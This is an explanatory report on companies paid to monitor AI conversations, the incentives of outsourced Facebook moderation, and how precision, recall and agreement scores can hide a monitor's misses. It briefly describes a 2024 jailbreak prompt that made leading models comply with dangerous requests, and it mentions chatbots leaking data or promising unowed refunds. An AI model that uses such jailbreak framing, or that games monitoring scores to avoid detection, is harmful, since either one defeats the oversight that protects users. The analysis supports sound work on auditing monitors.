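# Incentives and failure modes of commercial companies that monitor AI behavior

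## Who is paid to watch AI conversations, and what do they sell?

Monitoring vendors are companies paid to read, filter, score or test the exchanges between people and AI systems that other companies run. Some of their clients are developers, which train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others are deployers, which build products on a developer's model, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The trade grew out of trust and safety, the work of finding and acting on harmful content or conduct on an online service. Much of the argument over how far to trust these vendors depends on whether the client is also the party being monitored.

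Vendors watch both sides of the conversation. A user may ask a chatbot to help plan an attack or write a scam. The model may leak a customer's data or promise a refund that the company does not owe. When it works as an agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf), it may also install something dangerous on a company's machines. A report that the chatbot broke the rules may embarrass the company behind it, which a report about a user rarely does.

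### Reading, filtering and testing

Some vendors supply people who read conversations. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, which names the outside companies that handle its business customers' data, includes the outsourcing firm TaskUs and the consulting firm Accenture for "moderation of content". TaskUs handles the data in the Philippines, and Accenture does so in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. OpenAI also uses both firms for customer support. Another company, Cinder, supplies the software platform for the reviews. The reviewers see only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI may send them samples of content that its own models have flagged, meaning marked as possibly breaking a rule or showing danger, and the platform keeps the samples only for the period of review.

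The list, which OpenAI updated in June 2026, covers its business products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. It doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT, so it doesn't show who polices ordinary users' chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that other people read those chats to improve the models.

A live filter, which vendors usually call a guardrail, is software that checks each prompt before the model receives it and each response before the user sees it. It can block either one, or flag it and let it through. A human reader can look at the whole conversation after it has happened, but a filter has only a fraction of a second to check each message and can't take into account what comes later.

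Vendors also sell tests, before or after a product's release. In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to learn which prompts make it misbehave. According to Alice's *Case Studies*, the vendor sold this service to Lovable, a deployer whose AI tool builds software for its users. Developers bring in outsiders for the same reason. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes private bug bounties, run through the firm HackerOne, that pay people who find flaws in Anthropic's models. Such tests identify weaknesses, but only someone with access to live conversations can count how often real users run into them.

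### The path of a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when a user tells ChatGPT about a plan to hurt someone. Automated systems scan the text first, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material. If a system flags the conversation, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time.

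The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation or escalate it for closer review. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the same person from opening another. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also describes milder measures, including warnings and limits on sharing. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal.

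Some vendors also sell the record of each decision as a feature. Alice's *WonderFence*, a live filter, logs every decision and the reason for it so that the client can show the log to an auditor.

Outside reviewers handle only the middle step of this process. OpenAI's models select which conversations TaskUs or Accenture may see. The vendors assist with enforcement, but OpenAI remains in charge of it. If the models miss a dangerous conversation, the vendors' staff never see it.

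An escalation threshold sets how serious a flagged case must be before a reviewer passes it on or acts on it. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, showed how much this threshold can matter. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. More than seven months later, the shooter killed eight people, Global News reported. Owen and Hayes (2026) add in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo, that employees had debated a referral and the company's leadership decided against one.

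So the first check worked, and the flag reached people who took it seriously, but the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it came up today. OpenAI did miss a second account belonging to the shooter, which it discovered only after the shooter's name became public. One terrible case cannot settle where the threshold should be, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many harmless accounts looked similar that June.

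A monitor's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real violations. Its recall is the share of real violations that it flags. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are real violations. For example, if 100 conversations out of a million break a rule, and a monitor flags 1,000 conversations, of which 80 are real violations, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent.

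The counts that developers publish don't show what share of bans are mistaken or what share of violations are detected (recall). Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3 percent of the appeals. That percentage is a poor measure of mistaken bans, because Anthropic judged the appeals itself and some people with a good case presumably never filed one. It also doesn't measure recall, because users whose violations go unnoticed have no ban to appeal.

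### Alice and White Circle

Alice was called ActiveFence until January 2026. Since 2018 it has tracked extremism, fraud and manipulation campaigns for platforms where users post their own material. Bar (2026) writes in *Why We Became Alice* that the firm changed its name because the risk had changed. In Bar's account, AI models learned from the same malicious material that the firm had spent years identifying, and anyone can now use them to produce more of it in seconds.

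The older moderation business continues beside the new one. For AI systems, Alice sells a suite of products, one for each stage. WonderBuild attacks a model or application before launch and gives the client's security and legal teams evidence for approving the release. WonderFence filters live traffic. WonderCheck repeats the attacks after launch, on a schedule or on demand, to catch faults introduced by model updates or new attack techniques. The same firm can therefore test a system, filter its traffic, and test it again with the filter in place.

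WonderFence, Alice's filter, applies the client's own rules. Alice trains a separate detector for each policy and advertises a delay of less than a tenth of a second. One sample screen shows a detector for predatory behavior next to one for derogatory nicknames, and the filter can also block answers that are merely off-brand. In a product like this, the client largely defines what counts as a violation, so it seems that a harm to users that no policy covers could go unflagged, leaving no sign of a problem in the log.

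Alice's customer figures are its own claims. The firm says it safeguards more than 3 billion people and processes over a billion interactions between people and AI a day, and it names Amazon, NVIDIA, TikTok, Cohere and Lovable among its customers. A press release in TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026) also claims that Alice has protected seven of the ten largest foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. The release dates this protection back nearly a decade. Today's commercial chatbots are younger than that, so the 3 billion must include a great many people who were only using social networks. Alice also claims to cover more than 100 languages with its whole suite but more than 20 with WonderFence. The difference may only reflect two ways of counting, but someone who writes to a chatbot in a less common language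 would want to know which number applies.

White Circle, a Paris company with a staff of 20, is much smaller. Its founder, Denis Shilov, became known in 2024 for a prompt that told a model to stop acting like a chatbot and behave like software that just returns answers. According to Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, the prompt got every leading model to comply with dangerous requests it should have refused.

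White Circle sells software that sits between a company's users and its AI models and checks inputs and outputs in real time against policies the client writes. White Circle says the software catches malware requests and scams from users, and false statements, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised refund offers from models. Clients also choose the penalties for abusive users, from a cap on requests to a ban, and can send their users' labelled feedback to White Circle to improve its models, according to The Next Web's *White Circle raises $11m Seed for production AI control platform* (2026).

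The company claims to have handled more than a billion requests in total. Its announced customers are Lovable, which the other vendor also lists, and two large digital banks that it does not name. It has not disclosed its revenue.

White Circle also publishes tests. For KillBench, it ran more than a million experiments in which 15 models had to choose which of two fictional people would die. The choices shifted with details such as nationality, religion or phone brand. Nolan reports that the effect grew when the models had to answer in a fixed format that software can read, as commercial products often require. The study also serves as advertising, because it has helped the company present itself as an outside check on models, though the choice it tests is not much like anything a bank's chatbot does.

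Investors funded several AI monitoring firms in 2026. In May, White Circle raised $11 million, partly from people who work at the developers whose models it monitors. In September, Raindrop, which monitors AI agents, raised $35 million (Metinko, 2026, *Raindrop raises $35 million to monitor agents*). In November, Pretxt raised $5 million for software that compares an agent's actions with a company's rules and intervenes while the agent is still working (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*). These sums reflect what investors expect of the market, not how many conversations the firms monitor or how well they do it.

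### Who pays

In the simplest arrangement, a developer pays another company to monitor its model, as OpenAI does with TaskUs and Accenture, and as laboratories that build foundation models do with Alice. This creates a conflict of interest, because the developer can choose, instruct and dismiss the firm that might find fault with its product. The conflict is greater when the vendor has to judge the model's answers than when it only judges whether users have broken the rules, which seems to be the main task of OpenAI's outside moderators.

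A deployer may instead pay to watch a developer's model, as Lovable does with White Circle. Shilov argued for this arrangement to Nolan by saying that developers have mixed incentives. They charge for a model's input and output even when it refuses a harmful request, so they have less financial reason to block abuse before it reaches the model. Training a model to be safer can also make it worse at tasks such as coding. He also asked, "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's model outputs?" Shilov is selling the alternative, and he leaves out what a developer stands to lose from a public scandal. Still, a deployer did not build the model and has good reason to learn of its faults before its customers do. His argument is weaker on the deployer's own conduct, because a bank that pays for a filter also decides what the filter checks for, and it may lose a customer with every conversation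 it blocks.

The last option is for an outside body, such as a regulator, an insurer or a common fund, to pay the monitor, with neither the developer nor the deployer able to dismiss it. The clients that Alice and White Circle name are developers, deployers and online platforms. The better evidence on outside payment comes from other industries.

Large developers do much of the monitoring themselves. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a "small team" that reviews conversations about harming others and can ban accounts. Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs and runs its detection systems. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a third party's copy of Anthropic's June 2026 list, lists two companies for detecting fraud and abuse, Sift and Arkose Labs, and none for content moderation. This copy is weak evidence, but it fits with what Anthropic says about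 its team.

Developers that hire vendors publish few of the contracts. OpenAI's list gives the names of its moderation firms, the countries where they work and a phrase about the purpose. It gives no prices, targets or penalties, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI pays TaskUs by the hour, by the case or by how often its reviewers are right.

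## What did outsourced social media moderation reward?

TaskUs and Accenture, which review flagged content for OpenAI, did much the same work for Facebook years earlier. Journalists and researchers have described the Facebook work in far more detail than anyone has described AI monitoring. The vendors scored moderators mainly on how often an auditor agreed with them, and a moderator who fell a few points short could lose the job. This system rewarded moderators for deciding quickly, guessing what the auditor would think and arguing over every lost point, but not for telling Facebook that a rule made no sense.

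### Why Facebook hired vendors

In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) traces the practice to 2009, when 12 Facebook employees policed the site using a single page of rules. A year later, the team could no longer keep up with users' reports of spam, pornography and violence, so Facebook turned to outside firms, which were cheaper and could add or shed workers quickly. By 2020, about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and vendors employed the great majority of them.

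Accenture became the largest of these vendors. The New York Times investigated its partnership with Facebook in 2021, in an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*. Accenture supplied about 300 moderators in 2015 and about 3,000 a year later. By 2021, Facebook was paying Accenture at least $500 million a year for moderation and other services. TaskUs earned $150 million a year from Facebook, a third of its business.

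The reporters spoke to more than 40 people and read internal documents. They found that Facebook gave Accenture demanding hiring targets and performance goals, but they did not publish a formula for Accenture's fee. So it is easier to tell what a moderator gained or lost by a decision than what Accenture gained or lost.

The savings on pay are clearer. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) reports that the outsourcing firm Cognizant paid moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000.

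### The weekly score

Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of the Phoenix site, where about 1,000 people moderated posts. All had signed secrecy agreements, so he changed their names. One, whom he calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week.

Miguel had to decide whether each post broke Facebook's rules and, if it did, select the reason. A correct removal for the wrong reason counted as an error.

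Facebook then picked 50 or 60 of his decisions at random, roughly one in 27. A quality reviewer, also employed by Cognizant and paid a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged each one. Full-time Facebook staff checked some of the quality reviewer's verdicts. This process produced an agreement score, the share of a reviewer's decisions that a second reviewer agrees with. Facebook called it "accuracy", although both reviewers could be wrong.

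Miguel could appeal an error, which moderators called "getting the point back". Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a subject expert to approve them before the quality reviewer saw them.

Facebook's target was 95 percent, but the site never held that level for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92 when Newton published his article.

Three errors in a weekly sample of 50 decisions bring the score down to 94 percent, so luck mattered a good deal. A moderator whose decisions auditors would accept 97 percent of the time in the long run would still score below 95 percent in about one week in five, purely because of which decisions were audited. Averaging over several weeks would have reduced the effect of luck, but moderators told Newton that a handful of errors in a week could get someone fired.

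Other sites had a stricter target. Barrett gives Facebook's general goal as 98 percent accuracy. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, regularly missed it.

Facebook itself caused some errors. It changed its official policy about every two weeks and sent further guidance almost daily through an internal news feed, which did not show posts in date order. After a mass shooting, managers might tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of the feed.

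### What people did to keep their points

Miguel, a moderator, spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. Facebook had told its vendors not to press moderators to meet quotas, but moderators said in a Washington Post story carried by HeraldNet that having their accuracy constantly measured was just as stressful as a quota. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company was still trying to balance reviewers' well-being against quality and speed.

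Valera Zaicev worked in Dublin for another vendor, CPL. He first worked in Facebook's building, reviewing 60 to 80 cases a day from the former Soviet republics. The cases took careful reading in several languages, and Facebook's specialists were nearby to advise him. CPL then moved him to its own building, where his target rose to 350 cases a day. He told Barrett that quality fell and that moderators under such pressure tended to leave up posts that should have come down. The move also cut him off from the specialists, so the higher target may not have been the only reason quality fell.

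Asking for help took time. Every moderator Newton asked about this also said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising problems with Facebook, the client, apparently for fear of annoying it. Supervisors decided unclear cases themselves. When the rules did not clearly cover erotic choking, one team leader allowed such pictures unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

Joshua Sklar, who moderated for Accenture in Texas, said that workers who contacted Facebook directly about content risked a reprimand, and that Facebook was slower to learn of problems as a result. Facebook replied that anyone filtering content could escalate concerns.

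Moderators put a lot of effort into their appeals. Christopher Gray, another CPL moderator in Dublin, deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The quality reviewer found too little evidence that the baby was dead and refused to change the decision. Gray lost the point, and the picture went back up.

Some moderators went further than arguing. A quality reviewer in Phoenix, whom Newton calls Randy, found moderators waiting by his car five or six times in a year to threaten him over his verdicts. He began bringing a concealed gun to work. Cognizant told Newton that bringing the gun broke its policy and that it would have intervened if managers had known.

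Debrynna Garrett, a former moderator, told Barrett that disputes over scores in Tampa led to shouting and sometimes to fistfights. Her colleague Clifford Jeudy estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. Either the auditors were often wrong the first time or they gave in to pressure, so his final score was a poor guide to the quality of his work. Threatening an auditor is a crude form of metric gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure.

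Moderators had reason to protect their accuracy scores, because low ones could get them fired. Accenture employees said the company could dismiss people who made mistakes more than 5 percent of the time. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, said that CPL let them go when their scores fell to the mid-90s. Cognizant offered coaching first, but three former moderators told Newton that the coaching was often a pretext for pushing people out. Some moderators at risk of being fired appealed to Facebook, but Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook replied.

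Many of these accounts come from people with a grievance. Gray was suing Facebook and CPL, and Garrett was suing Facebook and Cognizant. Still, people at three vendors in two countries described the same pressure to satisfy the auditor. The companies mostly disputed how common the problems were, not how the scoring worked.

### Counting the mistakes

Barrett's best-known figure is an estimate that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day. He took a tenth of the more than three million items that users and automated systems reported to Facebook each day, because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had written in 2018 that moderators "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases".

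The calculation assumes that people reviewed all three million items, although software may have handled some of them. Zuckerberg also did not explain how Facebook counted wrong calls. His error rate is consistent with what Newton found in Phoenix, where auditors disagreed with roughly one decision in ten. The estimate gives a fair idea of the scale, but it leaves out harmful posts that neither people nor software flagged.

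### Working conditions and the $52 million settlement

Moderators in Phoenix watched videos of stabbings and drug cartel killings. Cognizant allowed them nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover. Some smoked marijuana on their breaks. Several moderators described panic attacks or other trauma symptoms that continued after they left and lost access to the company's counseling.

Some moderators also came to believe the conspiracy videos they were supposed to judge. One quality reviewer, whose verdicts counted toward other people's scores, tried to persuade colleagues that the Earth is flat. Most of the former moderators Newton met had quit after about a year, so the sites kept losing the people who knew the rules best.

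In late 2019, Accenture asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the job could harm their mental health. It had already renamed its counselors "wellness coaches" and told them not to diagnose anyone. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that moderators employed directly by platforms in Britain and the United States generally have good mental health care, while other moderators often do not.

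A group of moderators sued Facebook in California in 2018 over trauma from their work. Facebook argued that it was not liable because firms such as Accenture employed the moderators. The judge ruled against Facebook, and in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million, about a tenth of what it paid Accenture in a year, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement offered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States $1,000 each for medical screening, and up to $50,000 for those who could show serious harm.

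Facebook said the worst stories did not reflect most moderators' experience. It invited Newton to Phoenix, where five volunteers, with their boss sitting beside them, told him they felt safe and supported. One said most of what they saw was mild. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) promised standard contracts with stricter requirements for vendors and more focus groups with the vendors' employees. The company also commissioned independent audits of the vendors, but Arun Chandra, the executive in charge, would not discuss the findings with Barrett. Chandra said many vendor sites were better than Facebook's own offices.

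Cognizant told Barrett that its Tampa counselors were on site 12 hours a day and that it investigated all threats of violence. In October 2019 it announced that it would leave the moderation business, losing at least $240 million in revenue and 6,000 jobs. Accenture, which called the work essential to keeping the internet safe, kept Facebook as a client.

### What has changed since

Complaints about targets continued after these cases. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran six workshops with 33 people who work on or study moderation. Jan Smole, who had worked at Facebook and TikTok, said that moderators under pressure to be productive "game the system" by cutting corners, which leads to mistakes.

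Anne Disabato, a former Facebook product manager, said that working closely with the outsourcing sites was slow and grueling, and that people stopped doing it because Facebook's performance reviews rewarded new features instead. Her account suggests that a client can neglect its vendors without meaning to. But Blackwell held the workshops in mid-2022, and few of the participants had been outsourced moderators, so the study provides little evidence about vendors' sites today.

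Meta, Facebook's parent company, faced lawsuits over the treatment of moderators at Sama, its vendor in Kenya. It ended that contract and moved the work to Teleperformance, a vendor in Ghana. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025) reported low pay and punishing targets there. Moderators said they could not tell even their families who they worked for. Lawyers who visited called the conditions the worst they had seen in six years. Teleperformance responded that base pay was more than double the local minimum wage, and Meta said its contracts require counseling and above-average pay.

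Meta is now replacing much of this workforce with software. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). People would still decide the most serious matters, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. Meta aimed to raise that share above 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

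Vendors' staff are losing their jobs as contracts end. Telus International laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the loss of its Meta contract. A union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation against workers for exercising their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

Meta employees told The Guardian in November 2026 that the change to the new AI system had been "a mess", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that it should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people did and found 10 percent more violations. If people still got one case in ten wrong, as in 2018, the AI would get almost nine in every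 hundred wrong.

### From public posts to private conversations

Reviewing AI conversations is a similar job, in which a vendor's employee judges flagged items against the client's rules. Any client with thousands of these decisions to check will be tempted to audit a small sample and score reviewers on how often they agree with the auditor, since that is cheap. Reviewers of AI conversations may therefore face the same pressure to judge items as the auditor would. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the targets it sets for TaskUs or Accenture.

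Speed targets could do more damage in AI monitoring than in social media moderation. Many posts take only a few seconds to read, but a conversation with a chatbot can run to many pages, and the danger may build up slowly. A reviewer with 30 seconds would see little beyond the flagged message. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation, though, has an advantage over a Facebook moderator, who often had to guess what a post meant to the people involved, because a conversation usually contains more of its own context.

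Outsiders could check some of Facebook's decisions because they could see the posts. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica collected more than 900 examples from readers who thought Facebook had misapplied its rules. It asked Facebook about 49 of them, and Facebook admitted to 22 mistakes. Readers had picked the examples because they looked wrong, so the result doesn't measure the usual error rate, but Facebook did have to answer for particular decisions. Outsiders couldn't do the same with AI conversations unless users shared them.

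Facebook's users also did much of the detecting. In early 2020 its software was the first to flag only 15.6 percent of the bullying and harassment that the company acted on, and users reported the rest. The software's share was 88.8 percent for hate speech and higher still for nudity and graphic violence. Whether a post is bullying depends on who is speaking to whom, and the target knows when it has happened.

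A conversation with a chatbot usually has no bystander. A user who wants help with a scam will not report the conversation, and the intended victim never sees it. A user whom the chatbot misleads may not realize it. People can complain about answers they know are bad, but an AI monitor has to find most of the other cases without help. Recall is therefore more important in AI monitoring than it was in moderating Facebook, and harder for outsiders to estimate.

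Publicity also pushed Facebook to act. After users posted videos of killings in 2017, one of which drew about 370,000 views in a day, Zuckerberg announced 3,000 more moderators. But the public may not learn about a harmful chatbot conversation until someone gets hurt, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

The volume is probably larger as well. Alice alone claims to process more than a billion exchanges between people and AI a day, while Facebook's reviewers faced about three million flagged items. The two figures count different things, since most of Alice's exchanges presumably raise no flag, but they suggest that people could read only a small part of the traffic and that much depends on the software that selects it.

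A company that monitors a client's AI has more reason to hesitate before reporting bad news than Facebook's moderation contractors did. Managers at Cognizant, one of those contractors, were already reluctant to bother Facebook with questions about posts written by its users. Bad posts could embarrass Facebook and drive away advertisers, but American law shielded it from liability for most of what users posted. A reviewer who flags a chatbot's answer is reporting a defect in the client's own product, and it is much less clear that the same law would protect the client.

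## What can a good score hide?

A vendor can meet its target and still miss much of what its client hired it to find. The main score in outsourced moderation is how often a reviewer and an auditor agree, so it leaves out every mistake they both make. Software that catches nothing can still come close to 100 percent on overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, when there is little to catch. When a job or a fee depends on a score, people also have a reason to raise it in ways that are easier than doing better work.

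### When two reviewers agree

Miguel, the moderator in Phoenix, called his own accuracy score "fake." He told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant would get credit for a correct decision.

An agreement score can reveal that a reviewer is careless or has forgotten a rule, but not that the reviewer and the person checking their work both follow a bad rule. If the quality reviewers in Phoenix adopted the team leader's improvised rule about pictures of choking, every decision that followed it counted as correct. Facebook's own staff could notice the problem only if the verdicts they checked included one on such a picture.

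Workers may also be slow to challenge a rule they think is wrong. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied people in Venezuela and Argentina who label data for AI systems. They read 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. They found that poverty and dependence on the work left workers with little choice but to obey the instructions without question. If a client uses such labels both to train a filter and to test it, the filter can score well by repeating the client's mistakes.

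Some agreement is luck. Suppose two reviewers each flag one case in ten at random, without reading anything. They both flag 1 percent of the cases and both pass 81 percent, so they agree 82 percent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For reviewers who flag that often and agree on 92 percent of cases, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. Their agreement is only a little more than halfway between what chance would produce and perfect agreement.

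A small audit adds more uncertainty. For a score of 92 percent on 55 decisions, about as many as Cognizant audited for each moderator in a week, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 55) ≈ 0.07

The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the moderator's long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. The audit is therefore too small to distinguish a moderator whose long-run score is 92 percent from one who meets Facebook's target of 95. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take more than 300 audited decisions.

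The site's overall score was much steadier. With 55 audits for each of about 1,000 moderators, the margin of error shrinks to roughly a quarter of a point, so chance does not explain why Phoenix missed its target. But a larger audit only gives a more precise measure of how often auditors and moderators agree, and does not detect the mistakes they share.

### When the experts disagree

Better-qualified auditors also disagree with each other, so using them doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. These figures cover judgments of the chatbot's answers and don't measure how often clinicians would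 disagree about whether a user was in danger.

Disagreement this large limits how high any agreement score can be. Suppose each clinician has the same chance, p, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². For them to agree 71 to 77 percent of the time, p must be between about 82 and 87 percent.

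A monitor that was always right would therefore agree with a single clinician only 82 to 87 percent of the time and fail a 95 percent target. If the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, it would score even lower. To reach 95 percent, a monitor would need easier cases or would have to copy the habits of the clinician who marked it. Asking several clinicians to judge each case would give a better standard but cost several times as much.

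### A million conversations

Another difficulty for automated monitors is that danger is rare. Suppose 1,500 out of 1,000,000 chatbot conversations show real danger. A monitor with 80 percent recall flags 1,200 of those. With a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, it also wrongly flags one in every 200 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,200 (true positives, TP) | 300 (false negatives, FN) | 1,500 |
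| Harmless | about 4,990 (false positives, FP) | about 993,510 (true negatives, TN) | 998,500 |

The same four counts produce very different scores:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False alarm rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 0.5% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 19% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all conversations | 99.47% |

About four out of five flags are false alarms, yet the monitor's accuracy is above 99 percent, because nearly all the conversations are harmless and it passes nearly all of them. A monitor that flags nothing has an even higher accuracy, 99.85 percent, because it classifies all 998,500 harmless conversations correctly and misses only the 1,500 harmful ones.

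Now suppose the vendor raises the threshold for flagging a conversation, so that recall falls to 40 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent. The number of flags drops from 6,190 to about 1,600, which leaves the client's reviewers with a quarter as much to read. Precision doubles to 38 percent, accuracy rises to 99.81 percent, and fewer innocent users get flagged. But the monitor now misses 900 dangerous conversations instead of 300.

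The client would probably not notice. Its reviewers can calculate precision from the flagged conversations, but the misses are among the conversations nobody reads. Even with the original monitor, only about one unflagged conversation in 3,300 is dangerous, so finding the misses takes a very large audit.

These proportions are realistic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share was also 0.15 percent for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent for possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these initial estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

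It counted users, though, while the example counts conversations, and the shares depend on which unit is counted. The shares of messages were 0.05 percent for suicidal thoughts or intent (including implicit signs), 0.03 percent for attachment and 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania. If the monitor in the example had the same recall and false alarm rate but a base rate of 0.01 percent, fewer than two in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

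Scoring messages one at a time can also hide a failure. OpenAI has written that signs of danger may be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary talk. A monitor could make a defensible decision about every message and still miss a conversation that is alarming as a whole.

OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It has also found that ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company said it was adjusting its thresholds in response.

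### The EU's undefined "accuracy"

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) points out that a company could choose the measure and test data that give the most flattering result.

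A filter can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. One test used a simple filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It ran on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9 percent were toxic according to human labels. The filter was nearly 95 percent accurate, but removing nothing would have been about 94 percent accurate. Its precision was 58 percent and its recall was 33 percent, so it left two-thirds of the toxic comments up.

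Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall. They point out that the EU's AI Act also uses the word and that, according to the expert guidelines behind that act, other measures may suit some uses better. They also base their argument on the rights that moderation affects. Precision reflects how well a system respects freedom of expression, because each false positive restricts somebody's lawful speech. Recall reflects how well the system protects people from discrimination, because each false negative leaves illegal content such as hate speech online. A company trades precision against recall when it sets the threshold for removal, and a single accuracy figure hides that choice.

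Recall can mislead as well. Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities. Their estimates ranged from about 10 percent in a politics forum to 84 percent in a legal advice forum. Because records of removed comments were incomplete, they counted every removed comment as a personal attack. The legal advice forum also removes many off-topic comments, which may have inflated its score.

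The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) closed part of the gap. Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each automated moderation system. They still choose how to calculate these figures, but they must describe their method.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports from eight large platforms under the new rules. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 percent, presumably rounded, and a recall of 52 percent. Without the recall figure, nobody outside the company would know that, by Facebook's own count, its software missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy and 0.15 percent recall for users' content, but 99.96 percent recall for advertisements. The 0.15 percent may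 reflect how YouTube calculated recall more than how much its software missed.

X, formerly Twitter, reported a recall of almost 99 percent, nearly twice Facebook's figure, but the difference may be because Facebook searched harder for the violations it had missed. So the new rules make it harder for a platform to hide a weak result behind overall accuracy, but they don't yet make platforms comparable. They also put the duty to report on platforms rather than vendors, so a bank that buys a filter for its chatbot would have to ask the vendor for these numbers.

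### Ways to raise a score

A vendor can improve its precision by choosing the test data. Precision depends on the base rate, b, as well as on recall, r, and the false alarm rate, f:

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The monitor in the million-conversation example has a precision of 19 percent when 0.15 percent of conversations are dangerous. On a test set in which 15 percent are dangerous, the same monitor, with the same recall and false alarm rate, has a precision of 97 percent. The vendor could truthfully quote the 97 percent. If the vendor also filled the test set with blatant threats and cheerful small talk, recall would probably rise and the false alarm rate would probably fall.

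When OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model in October 2025, it picked conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses. On the mental health test, 92 percent of the new model's responses complied with OpenAI's standards, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. That means failures fell by almost 90 percent on the test. OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65 percent in live traffic for the same kind of conversation. The company published both figures and warned that the test did not represent ordinary use. A seller who quoted only the test result would overstate the improvement users would see.

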